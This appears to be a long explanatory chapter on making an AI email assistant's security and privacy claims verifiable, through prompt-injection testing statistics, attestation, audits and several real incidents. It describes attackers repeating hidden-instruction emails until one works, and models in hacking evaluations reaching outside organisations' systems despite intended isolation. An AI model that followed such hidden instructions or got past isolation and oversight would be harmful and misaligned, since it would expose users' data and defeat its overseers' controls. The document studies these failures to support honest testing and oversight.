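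The company also has to define a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* counts failures among 9,000 answers from each model under three definitions. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, the next adds answers where the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. About 6% of the answers from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, were gibberish, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in about 14% of its answers. For claim 6, the company would have to decide whether the assistant has "acted on" a hidden instruction if it only repeats the instruction in a summary.

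### What the bound assumes, and how attackers break it

The 3/*n* bound requires independent trials. If the company's 300 test emails are small variations on five templates, they may provide little more evidence than five trials would. The 9,000 answers per model in the stress-testing study came from only 90 prompts, so they are strong evidence of how answers to the same prompt vary but much weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new prompt.

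The test conditions must also match the conditions of use. An assistant that resists hidden instructions in English may do worse in Polish. Strictly, the count must restart after any change to the snapshot, the system prompt or the filter, because the old trials tested a different product. Three million trials at one per second take almost five weeks, so a company that edits its prompt every week would never finish. It could run many trials at once, but it would still need three million different, realistic emails.

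Kaur adds that a model must not have just learned to pass the test. If the developer trained model X on the same public collection of attacks that the email company later tests it with, the model could have a clean record because it has seen those attacks before.

More sophisticated statistics can't remove the need for assumptions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for deciding when to stop testing. Testers bound the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure they have not yet seen, and they stop once the bound drops below a limit they chose beforehand. The simplest version assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, a fixed pattern of how likely each input is. If testers assume nothing else about that distribution, any bound set before they see the data has to be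 100%, because they could always have missed a vast number of individually rare failures.

Testing an assistant on randomly chosen emails can greatly understate its failure rate under attack, because attackers choose their wording. If only one wording in a million gets past the assistant, random tests will almost never find it. But an attacker who finds it can send it to every customer, and it may work nearly every time.

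Even a clumsy attacker benefits from repetition. If each of her emails has an independent 1% chance of working, she needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. This is the same calculation as for the company's clean record, but here it favors the attacker. A real attacker would probably need fewer attempts because she can learn from her failures. Kaur considers testing that adapts in this way the most important open question for the theory, since it could change the statistics behind the bounds.

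### When Copilot summarised confidential mail

Software barriers also fail. One failed in early 2026 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product very similar to the assistant on the example page. Copilot can summarise a user's mail, and an administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that tells Copilot to leave out items with a label such as "Confidential". According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a "code issue" let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such a policy. Other folders appeared to be unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that a sent message presumably includes its whole thread, with mail that other people wrote.

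Office365ITPros reports that customers first raised the problem on 21 January. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft may have been referring with that date either to the first reports or to the update that broke the policy. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. On 19 February, it was still monitoring the rollout. The alert attracted little attention for two weeks, and The Stack suspects its bland wording was why. It referred to Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages" and did not make clear that a security policy had stopped working.

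Microsoft later gave the same explanation to The Stack and ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". It conceded that Copilot had not behaved as intended, because it is designed to exclude protected content.

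The first part of this explanation is plausible, because the drafts and sent mail came from the user's own mailbox. The statement about data protection policies is harder to accept, because an administrator had written a policy to keep Copilot away from confidential mail and Copilot used it anyway. Microsoft may have meant that the policy's settings had not changed, but customers had paid for the policy to work. Microsoft also did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside customers' organisations.

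According to Microsoft, the permissions worked but the software barrier failed. If the example page had also promised that the assistant never reads mail marked confidential, that promise would have been false for at least 13 days before Microsoft issued its alert, while claim 3 would have remained true.

Customers could have detected the fault if they had tested the right folder. The Office365ITPros article describes a test in which its author sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot found the message but correctly declined to reveal its content. Microsoft's fix had reached the author's account by then, so the test didn't show how Copilot had behaved in January. An administrator who ran the same test in January with a message in the inbox would have seen the same result and wrongly concluded that the policy worked everywhere.

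### Test environments that were not isolated

In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed that models had reached other organisations' real systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the isolation failed and that models reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left internet access open in an outside partner's test environment, and that models reached three organisations' systems.

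The developers were testing hacking ability with deliberately reduced safeguards, and the tests did not involve products for customers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products, and Anthropic says its test infrastructure has no access to customer data. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often office assistants fail. They are relevant to claim 5 because the people responsible for the isolation believed it was in place.

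Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that this was false. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. If the email company had made the same mistake, its page could have carried the false claim "no route to the open internet" for three months, with everyone involved believing it.

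According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the company missed or did not act on several signs that isolation was failing. A company with poor monitoring may therefore list no known failures on its transparency page simply because it hasn't found any. Outside investigators also examined the OpenAI incident, but transparency pages normally get no such outside check.

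In a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. The email company could similarly have a program on the assistant's servers try to open a forbidden connection every day and after every update.

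This kind of test is much more informative than the tests for claim 6, because a network rule normally treats a connection the same way each time. One attempt shows whether that path is open at that moment, and repeating it 300 times would add almost nothing. It is harder to think of every path to test. A daily check would probably reveal a connection left open by mistake, but it might miss a gap that only a determined attacker or a highly capable model would find.

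### Wording that a company can defend

A defensible claim about a restriction names the mechanism, gives the date of the last test, lists known failures and states what the claim excludes. The example company could rewrite claim 5 as follows, with invented details:

> The assistant has no permission to send email from your account. Your email service enforces this, and your administrator can check it in the list of permissions. On our own servers, network rules block all outgoing connections from the assistant except those to your email service, the model's host and our listed subprocessors. We test these rules daily, most recently on 1 September 2026. From 3 to 9 June 2026, a faulty rule left one other connection open. A user can still send a draft that the assistant wrote.

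This version separates what the customer can check from what depends on the company. It also replaces "no route" with a list of permitted destinations, which is less impressive but more likely to be true. The June entry gives the restriction that failed and the dates, so customers can work out whether the failure affected them. Microsoft could have made its first alert about Copilot more useful by saying that DLP policies were not being applied to two folders.

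The exceptions to a restriction need to be checked as carefully as the restriction itself. Microsoft's preview documentation for the Copilot policy states that a labelled item can still appear among the sources listed under an answer, although Copilot does not use its content. A customer might well object if a document's title is itself confidential. Administrators can also mistake the label for the restriction, since a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" without any rule that keeps Copilot away from it. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) advises administrators to check which usage rights a label grants and whether a DLP rule applies to Copilot before they tell their legal department that Copilot cannot read a set of files.

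Claim 6 needs more rewriting, because the original wording promises something that no test could establish:

> We instruct the model to treat incoming mail only as material to summarise, and a filter checks each message first. On 1 September 2026, we sent the complete system 2,000 emails with hidden instructions, based on 40 attacks designed by an outside security firm. It followed the instructions in 14 emails, all based on two of those attacks. We count a failure whenever the assistant follows any instruction in the hidden text, including one to change a summary. We repeat the test after every change to the model, the system prompt or the filter. Attackers may find methods we have not tried.

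The overall failure rate is 0.7%, but all 14 failures came from two attacks with 50 emails each, so those attacks worked about 14% of the time. An attacker who knew about them would use only those two. The company should therefore publish the failure rate for each attack as well as the overall rate, and it can do so without describing either attack.

Disclosing 14 failures will probably lose some buyers to a competitor that keeps claiming its assistant "does not act on hidden instructions". But that claim would be false if the competitor's assistant followed hidden instructions in even one email. Customers who read the rewritten claim 6 know to expect some failures, so they can decide which mailboxes to keep the assistant out of.

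## Technical proof of what software is running

Customers can't detect staff access to their conversations, so they normally have to trust the company on claim 7. But a few large companies have built systems in which the user's device sends a request only after the server proves which software it is running. Outsiders can inspect that software to see whether it gives staff any way to read the text. The same technique could support the strongest form of claim 1, that the machine answering a request has loaded only the 1 September snapshot of model X.

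The proof works in five steps:

1. The company builds a version of its server software and computes its content hash.
2. It enters the hash in a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but not removed or altered without detection. It also publishes the software, so that researchers can examine it.
3. When a server starts, its hardware hashes the software being loaded. The result is called a measurement. The hardware signs it with a key built into the chip, and this signed statement is an attestation.
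4. The user's device checks the signature and checks that the measurement matches an entry in the log.
5. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

### Hashes and the public log

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size, even a model of several hundred gigabytes, into a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Attestation is meant to show which file a machine has loaded, which Replicate's hashes alone cannot do.

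A log may have a million entries, and a phone should not have to download them all before it summarises an email. Log operators therefore arrange the entries in a Merkle tree. For four entries, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get one hash for AB and one for CD, and finally hashes those two together. The operator signs this last hash, called the root, which depends on every entry.

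To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends the phone an inclusion proof, which here consists of two hashes, those of D and AB. The phone hashes C itself, combines the result with D's hash to get CD, combines that with AB, and checks the outcome against the signed root. A log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a million entries need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

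When the log grows, the root changes, and a similar proof shows that the new tree still contains the old one. A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show the second only to a chosen victim, whose phone would then accept a build that no researcher has seen. Independent parties can expose this by comparing the roots they receive. It also helps if another company runs the log. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on WhatsApp's message summaries, Cloudflare maintains the log for Meta's system, so Meta could not show a victim a second log on its own.

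### Linking the encryption key to the software

A dishonest server could copy the attestation of an honest one. To make a copy useless, the honest server creates a pair of keys in protected hardware and ties the public key to its attestation. The private key never leaves the machine, so a server that copies the attestation can't decrypt what the user's device sends. Apple's technical account of its system, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes how the device encrypts each request with a key and shares that key only with servers whose attested measurements match a software release in the public log.

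The server still has to decrypt the request before the model can answer it. Newer processors from AMD and Intel can prevent the host of a rented machine from reading the decrypted text in memory. AMD's version does this by encrypting each virtual machine's memory separately (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

For claim 1, the measurement would have to cover both the model's weights and the program that runs them. If the developer of model X also published the hash of the weights it evaluated, outsiders would have, for the weights at least, the chain of custody that no provider in the Silent Updates Scorecard offered. The system prompt and filters would need hashes too. Meta's log already includes hashes of prompts, according to NCC Group. Outsiders can tell from a hash that a prompt has changed, but they can read the prompt only if the company publishes the text.

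The check is simplest for an open model. CyberInsider reports that NCC Group confirmed that the WhatsApp system used Meta's open Llama 3 8B Instruct, which anyone can download and hash. That hash will match the server's only if the server loads exactly the same file. Quantizing the model, or even changing its file format, produces a different hash.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. Apple designed it to address the problem in claim 7. It left out general-purpose logging and remote shells, which administrators normally use to log in to a server. Only metrics and log entries of types specified in advance can leave the machine. The server deletes a user's data after answering the request, and at every restart it discards the encryption keys for its storage, which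 makes anything left there unreadable.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone from picking out a particular user's requests. An outside company runs a relay that hides the device's IP address, and each device encrypts its request so that only a small subset of servers can read it. An attacker who took over one server would see a small, roughly random share of the traffic.

Apple promises to publish every production build, along with research tools and some of the security-critical source code. Researchers can boot the server software on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. SecurityWeek reports that Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. Apple gives researchers far more than most companies do, but a release may appear in the log up to 90 days before Apple publishes the software. During that time, phones can send data to a build that no outsider has been able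 to examine. If the build were malicious, researchers could prove it afterwards, which should deter Apple but would not help the people whose data had already been sent.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices that communicates with PCC in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. Apple writes the code for both the device and the server, and if the device skipped the comparison in step 4, the log and the attestation would protect nobody. The researchers found that the devices do use the published protocol, and that the server's answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests.

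They also found differences between the documentation and the live service. A device proves that it may use PCC with a long-lived token and a supply of one-time tokens:

- The same one-time token worked between two and five times.
- Tokens copied from another Mac also worked, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the two kinds of token belong together.
- The server accepted a long-lived token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. Apple's published source code contains a check of that signature, but it seemed to be switched off.

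These checks mainly protect Apple from unauthorised use, and none of the three findings exposed what users had written. The findings are still awkward for Apple, which invites people to trust the system by reading its code. Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the source and get exactly the program Apple runs. Researchers therefore have to study the finished program, and Apple has removed the labels that would make this easier.

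According to the paper, automatic previews of email messages on macOS 15.4 ran on the device, while summaries on request and suggested replies used PCC. The device selected where to process each task without telling the user. Apple does let users check afterwards, and SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data* explains how to export a report of the requests an iPhone has sent to PCC.

### Google's and Meta's systems

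Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, gives Pixel phones access to larger Gemini models. The phones use attestation to check Google's AMD-based servers before connecting, and relays run by other companies hide where requests come from. But Google stated in its technical brief that the first release relied on an external auditor who had validated the design, and that mechanisms for deeper independent verification would come later. At launch, outsiders therefore had to rely much more on a report than on software they could inspect, although the code that sets up encrypted sessions belongs to an open-source project called Oak.

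The auditor was NCC Group, a security company. According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC Group found a weakness in the relay that could allow users to be identified from the timing of messages under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because the traffic of many simultaneous users makes it hard to match a request to a person. NCC Group also found three problems in how Google had implemented attestation. In its full report, NCC Group (2025) noted limits to its coverage of several components, including attestation, the relay and the log, but considered the coverage reasonable overall.

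Meta's Private Processing can summarise WhatsApp users' messages, and Meta says it does so without giving the company access to them. It runs on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs). Meta (2025) promised to publish components of the system and a detailed design paper, and to pay outside researchers who find flaws. Meta also hired two security companies before launch, and their reports are public.

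NCC Group made 21 findings. One was that WhatsApp obtained encryption keys directly from Meta, so in theory Meta could have given a particular user a special key and recognised that user's requests. Another was that missing checks on the age of log proofs would have let an attacker keep running an outdated, vulnerable build. Meta fixed 16 of the 21 issues, including these two. One low-risk issue was still pending, and Meta formally accepted the risk of the other four.

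The second company made 28 findings and rated eight as high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that these could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. Several concerned the attestation itself. The server read some settings after the hardware had measured the software, so an attacker could have used a setting to load extra code without invalidating the attestation. The system also relied on the firmware's own report of its patch level instead of the chip maker's certificate. The attestation carried no evidence of when the server had made it, so an attacker who once stole a server's session key could have kept impersonating that server.

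CyberInsider reports that Meta addressed all 28 issues before release, though "addressed" may include accepting a risk, as Meta did with four of NCC Group's findings. heise online's *Writing Help* is more cautious and attributes to Meta the statement that the critical design flaws have been fixed.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Apple Intelligence | AI features on Pixel phones | AI features in WhatsApp |
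| What outsiders get | Production builds, some source code, research tools | Technical brief, audit report, open-source session code | White paper, two audit reports, log run by Cloudflare |
| Who reviewed it | Academic researchers | NCC Group, hired by Google | NCC Group and Trail of Bits, hired by Meta |
| What they found | Token checks weaker than documented | A timing weakness and three attestation problems | 49 findings in total |

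Meta's long list of flaws doesn't mean that its system is the worst of the three, because two teams spent months examining it with the company's cooperation, while Dittmar and colleagues had to work from outside and concentrated on Apple's devices. All three systems had flaws that an ordinary customer could not have found. In Meta's case, a phone could have received a valid attestation from a compromised server.

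### Where Apple's Gemini-based features run

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. Shrivastava's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* reports that they also said Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and PCC. PCC then ran only in Apple's data centres. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extended the name to servers in Google Cloud, which handle the most demanding tasks, so the January statement remained true even though the machines had changed.

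The arrangement was in use by November 2026. Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) describes Apple's most capable cloud model as running on Nvidia processors in Google Cloud under an extension of PCC. Apple's own servers still handle other requests, so users cannot tell from the term "Gemini-based" alone whose data centre a request goes to. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that iPhones now show a permission prompt for features that use Google's servers.

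Apple intends the same kind of proof to cover Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in both its own data centers and Google Cloud. It approves all the PCC software in Google Cloud, and its devices trust only software it has approved. It has promised to publish those builds too, and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), adds that the two companies developed an open-source version of the software that runs beneath Apple's on each machine.

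On Apple's own servers, the proof begins with Apple's chips, but in Google Cloud it depends on Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest or careless supplier should not be able to break the proof. Apple also keeps a public, append-only ledger of the Google machines that belong to PCC.

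Apple acknowledged in June that these protections were incomplete and said it would ramp up to the full set during the summer preview. It planned an updated security guide for later in the year. Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant, began reaching the public in beta in September. A company that built its own promises on PCC should ask Apple when it completed the protections, because the June statement shows only that Apple planned to complete them.

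### What a valid proof leaves open

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small demonstration of what a device can't learn from attestation. Their example was an Apple service that certifies photographs as genuine. The phone uploads the raw picture to PCC, where software checks its origin and converts it to an ordinary JPEG. They simulated the attestation, the log and the phone on a local machine instead of using Apple's servers, and wrote two versions of the server software. Both returned the same photo, but one kept nothing afterward, while the other secretly kept a gradient, a record of how a model would adjust its weights to learn from that picture.

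The researchers entered both versions in the log. Both passed every check across 27 photographs, and the pictures they returned were identical down to the last byte. Yet the researchers could rebuild the input of the second version's model almost perfectly from the gradient. Suppose one unit in the first layer of this kind of model computes *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the list of pixel values, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. If δ is how strongly the model's error depends on that unit's output, the gradient is δ*x* for the weights and δ for the constant. Dividing the first by the second gives *x*, the picture.

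The result is less dramatic given how much data the server kept. The model's input was a copy of the photo shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, which has 12,288 colour values and takes up about 48 KB at four bytes each. The gradient was also about 48 KB, so the server had in effect kept a small copy of the photo. On Apple's servers, a program like this would also have to get the data past the storage wipe and the limits on what can leave the machine. Apple would also have to publish the program, and a researcher might notice what it does.

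Husain and Nguyen argue that a matching hash shows which program is running, but somebody still has to establish what the program does. A phone can't determine that, so its user depends on researchers with the time and skill to read the published software, and on Apple's willingness to act on what they find. To verify claim 7, the researchers would have to confirm that the software contains no remote login, no hidden log and no debugging tool that copies text. Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple trains on anyone's photographs.

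The proof adds even less for some of the other claims. A genuine copy of model X may still follow a hidden instruction in an email, so claim 6 remains a behavioural limit. Attestation also covers only the attested machine. If the assistant looks up a meeting in an outside calendar service, that service receives the query on ordinary servers and may keep it indefinitely. The email service likewise still stores the messages, and its staff may be able to read them even if the assistant's servers are attested.

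### Trust in the chips

Everything so far assumes that the chip signs only true statements. The chip maker certifies the signing keys, so it could certify a false one, or a government might order it to. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter who raised this objection to Google's system. The objection is correct, and no software that Apple, Google or Meta publishes can rule out a false key. Of the three, Apple has the best safeguard because it requires two independent vendors, and a forgery would need both to cooperate or be compromised.

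Honest chip makers also make mistakes. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned customers about three flaws in AMD's Turin processors that could leak data between programs on the same virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Customers had to install updates and restart their machines. A device that checks an attestation should therefore also check that the server has the latest fixes. Meta's system originally based this check on what the firmware reported about itself.

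Physical attacks are harder to repair. In autumn 2025, academic teams published several attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which someone with access to a server inserts a small, inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. The attacker can then defeat the memory protection on Intel and AMD servers by watching or manipulating the encrypted traffic. In some of the attacks, the researchers also extracted the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can run any software and present it as the approved version. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these features to withstand such physical attacks, and that operators must protect the machines.

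That reply is reasonable if the worry is a burglar. It is less reassuring for claim 7, because the user also wants protection from the operator. The company or its host owns the building, employs the technicians and can open a server at any time.

Apple anticipated attackers with physical access when it designed PCC. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server reaches the data centre. PCC also spreads requests across servers at random, so an attacker who opens one server can't choose whose data it receives. The ledger of Google's machines should also help, because a key stolen from a machine that isn't listed would be rejected. An attack is still possible, but an attacker who wanted one person's messages would have to tamper with many servers without anyone noticing.

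### Cost, and why few products offer this

The hardware is becoming easier to get. Cloud hosts already rent out GPUs with this protection, and in November 2026 Google and AMD announced a cloud version of Google's own AI chips that has it, which IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) describes as the first. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports Google's claim that the protection barely reduces performance, but a seller's figure for its own product is weak evidence. Smaller companies would not have to start from scratch, because OpenPCC provides an open-source framework for building such systems.

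Other burdens on the email company would probably be larger. It would have to publish every build of its server software, including parts it may regard as trade secrets. Its engineers could no longer open a failed request to see what went wrong, and it would struggle to spot customers who misuse the assistant or use real conversations to improve it. It would also need expert reviewers. Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of work into reviewing Meta's system and still reported 28 findings after Meta's own engineers had finished with it.

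The user's device also needs software to run the check. Apple and Google can include it in a phone's operating system, and Meta can include it in the WhatsApp app. If employees use the assistant through a web page, the email company's server delivers the page's code every time they open it. If the company wanted to read one employee's messages, it could send her a version of the page that skips the check. To prevent this, the check would need to run in an installed program or a browser extension, ideally one whose own releases appear in a public log.

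Most customers don't ask for technical proof of what software is running. When a contract and an audit report satisfy them, the company has little reason to rebuild its servers to provide that proof. Buyers who have never heard of attestation won't notice that it's missing from a transparency page.

A more basic problem with the example page is that the company says in claim 4 that it keeps prompts for 30 days, whereas Apple's system is designed to keep nothing after it has answered. If the company holds the keys to the stored prompts, somebody on its staff can probably arrange to read them. To also claim that its staff cannot read conversations, it would have to encrypt the stored prompts with keys that only the customer holds. Otherwise, even with a perfect attestation, it could honestly say only that its staff cannot read a conversation while the assistant is processing it.

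## What an independent audit adds, and where audits fail

Attestation identifies the software on a server, but it can't show a customer that the email company deletes stored prompts after 30 days or keeps them out of training. An auditor can visit the company, read its logs and question its engineers. If she reports what she found, claim 4 becomes an audited commitment, a stated promise that an independent party has tested against non-public evidence and reported on. How much the audit adds depends on which evidence she examined, and the company strongly influences that choice.

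### Claim 4 in a SOC 2 examination

Many business customers ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report before signing a contract. Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, calls the report the "de facto signal of trust" in business software and says buyers tend to stop asking questions once they have one.

An accounting firm prepares the report under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The email company hires and pays the firm and writes the system description that the firm examines, so the company decides which products and servers to include.

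The standards have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add any others. This choice matters for claim 4 because the criteria on disposing of data belong to confidentiality and privacy. The company could get a perfect result on a security-only report without ever deleting a prompt.

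If the company includes both, it then lists its controls, the procedures it relies on to keep its promises. For claim 4, these might be a nightly program that deletes prompts older than 30 days, a rule that a manager must approve every export of stored prompts, and a technical barrier between the stored prompts and any system used for training. If the company lists no control on training, the auditor may never test the second half of the claim.

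In a Type II examination, the auditor tests whether the controls worked throughout a period the company chooses, usually three to twelve months. She interviews staff, inspects settings and asks for records. She may test the deletion program only once, reasoning that it does the same thing every night, and then check how the company controls changes to it. Approvals depend on people, so she would test a sample, often around 25.

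Suppose engineers exported prompts 400 times during the year to investigate faults, and four of those exports had no approval. An auditor who checked a random sample of 25 exports would miss all four about 77% of the time. If 40 exports had no approval, the auditor would miss them all only about 7% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a rule that staff routinely ignore, but it often misses a rare breach, and one unapproved export could put customers' mail into a training set.

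The auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitable and worked "in all material respects" to provide reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments. She does not certify that every prompt was deleted before day 31. If her sample included an unapproved export, she would list it as an exception but could still give a clean opinion if she judged it minor. The list of tests and exceptions is therefore often more useful to a customer than the opinion.

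The company can also leave its subprocessors out of the examination. Customers then need the model host's report to learn about the host's copies of their prompts. An auditor who starts from the company's own description might also miss the overlooked error-tracking service.

A SOC 2 report is restricted to customers, prospective customers and others who know enough about the system to interpret it, and companies usually ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. An employee whose mail the assistant summarises will probably never see it. The company can also pay for a SOC 3 report, a shorter public version that leaves out the tests and their results.

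A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. The auditor checks that the deletion program exists and would work, but not that it ran all year. A company could switch the program on a week before that date. Young companies often start with Type I because they have no history to test, which is reasonable as long as customers notice whether the page says "I" or "II".

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation manages its work with AI. An auditor might use claim 4 as an example when checking that these processes work. But a company could earn a certificate after deciding, through a well-documented process, to keep prompts for ten years, so the certificate doesn't show that the assistant deletes anything. It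 is also no evidence of how the assistant responds to a hidden instruction.

| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Design of controls | Design and working of controls | The organisation's management system for AI |
| Time | One date | Usually 3 to 12 months | Three-year certificate with yearly checks |
| Result | Auditor's opinion | Auditor's opinion, with tests and exceptions | Certificate |
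| Usual readers | Customers, in confidence | Customers, in confidence | Anyone can see the certificate, but not the audit report |
| Evidence for claim 4 | The company had a suitable deletion process | The process worked in the tests | The company has a way of setting and reviewing such rules |

### The case for looking behind the page

Neither scheme tests an AI developer's claims about the safety of its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent experts would use confidential material to verify what developers of the most capable models claim about safety and security.

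Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on publication alone because some of the evidence has to stay secret and much of the rest needs an expert to interpret it. For example, explaining exactly how a developer's filters recognise questions about biological weapons would help people get around them. If a company publishes only what is safe to disclose, readers have to trust its judgement on everything else, and Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of self-checking in other industries. They also expect public information to become less useful, partly because developers may keep their riskiest systems for internal use. Readers of a transparency page would then have no good way to match their confidence to the actual risk.

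The company could describe its retention settings in detail without helping an attacker, so the need for secrecy is a poor excuse for vagueness about claim 4 on the example page. But it can't publish the most direct evidence for that claim, the stored prompts, because they contain customers' mail.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, and Apollo Research. These organisations would gain work or influence if developers accepted more audits. However, the paper devotes several pages to how audits fail and describes what weaker audits can't detect.

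The proposal leaves out firms that only build on other companies' models, such as the email company. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. This seems right for claim 6, which is a behavioural limit, but less convincing for claim 4, because an auditor can check whether the email company deletes prompts without knowing how the developer trained model X.

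### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean three weeks of testing or years of supervision. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | What auditors could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, plus limited internal information about it | Heavy | They found no glaring problem in the system they tested |
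| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the models' inner workings, internal safety documents, log samples and staff in several departments | Moderate: they test the statements directly but assume that nobody is actively deceiving them | The company ran its safety tests as described and followed its own release rules |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any area | Low, though they assume that their monitoring works | The company has no undisclosed major training runs |
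| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Minimal: they design the checks to catch deliberate cheating | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction even if it has tried to evade it |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They listed METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers, and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, were not yet feasible. Even with large investments, they expected AAL-3 no earlier than 2027, possibly early that year, and AAL-4 perhaps towards the end of 2027.

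At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company serves. This bears directly on claim 1 because it would supply the missing link in the chain of custody. At AAL-1, auditors might test a snapshot thoroughly without establishing that users get the same model.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A leading developer can easily afford this, but the company behind an email assistant might not be able to. It wouldn't need to for most of its claims, because checking whether a deletion program runs doesn't require treaty-style inspections.

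### Findings that lapse

An auditor's conclusion about the assistant may be correct in June and wrong by August. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the product. If a material change breaks one of these conditions, the certificate would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that can change at any time.

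A SOC 2 report on the year to 30 June 2026 contains no evidence about July, but customers may go on using it until the next one arrives. Companies often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", which states that nothing important has changed since the period ended. The company writes this letter itself, so customers have only an unaudited statement for those months.

Under the lapse rule, adding the error-tracking service would suspend any finding on claim 4, but only if someone told the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also concede that there is no agreement on which changes are big enough to count. Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure triggers have the same problem.

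Until such a rule exists, a transparency page can at least give the dates the audit covered. A single line such as "SOC 2 Type II, security and confidentiality, July 2025 to June 2026, excluding our model host" prevents several wrong assumptions by customers.

### How audits go wrong

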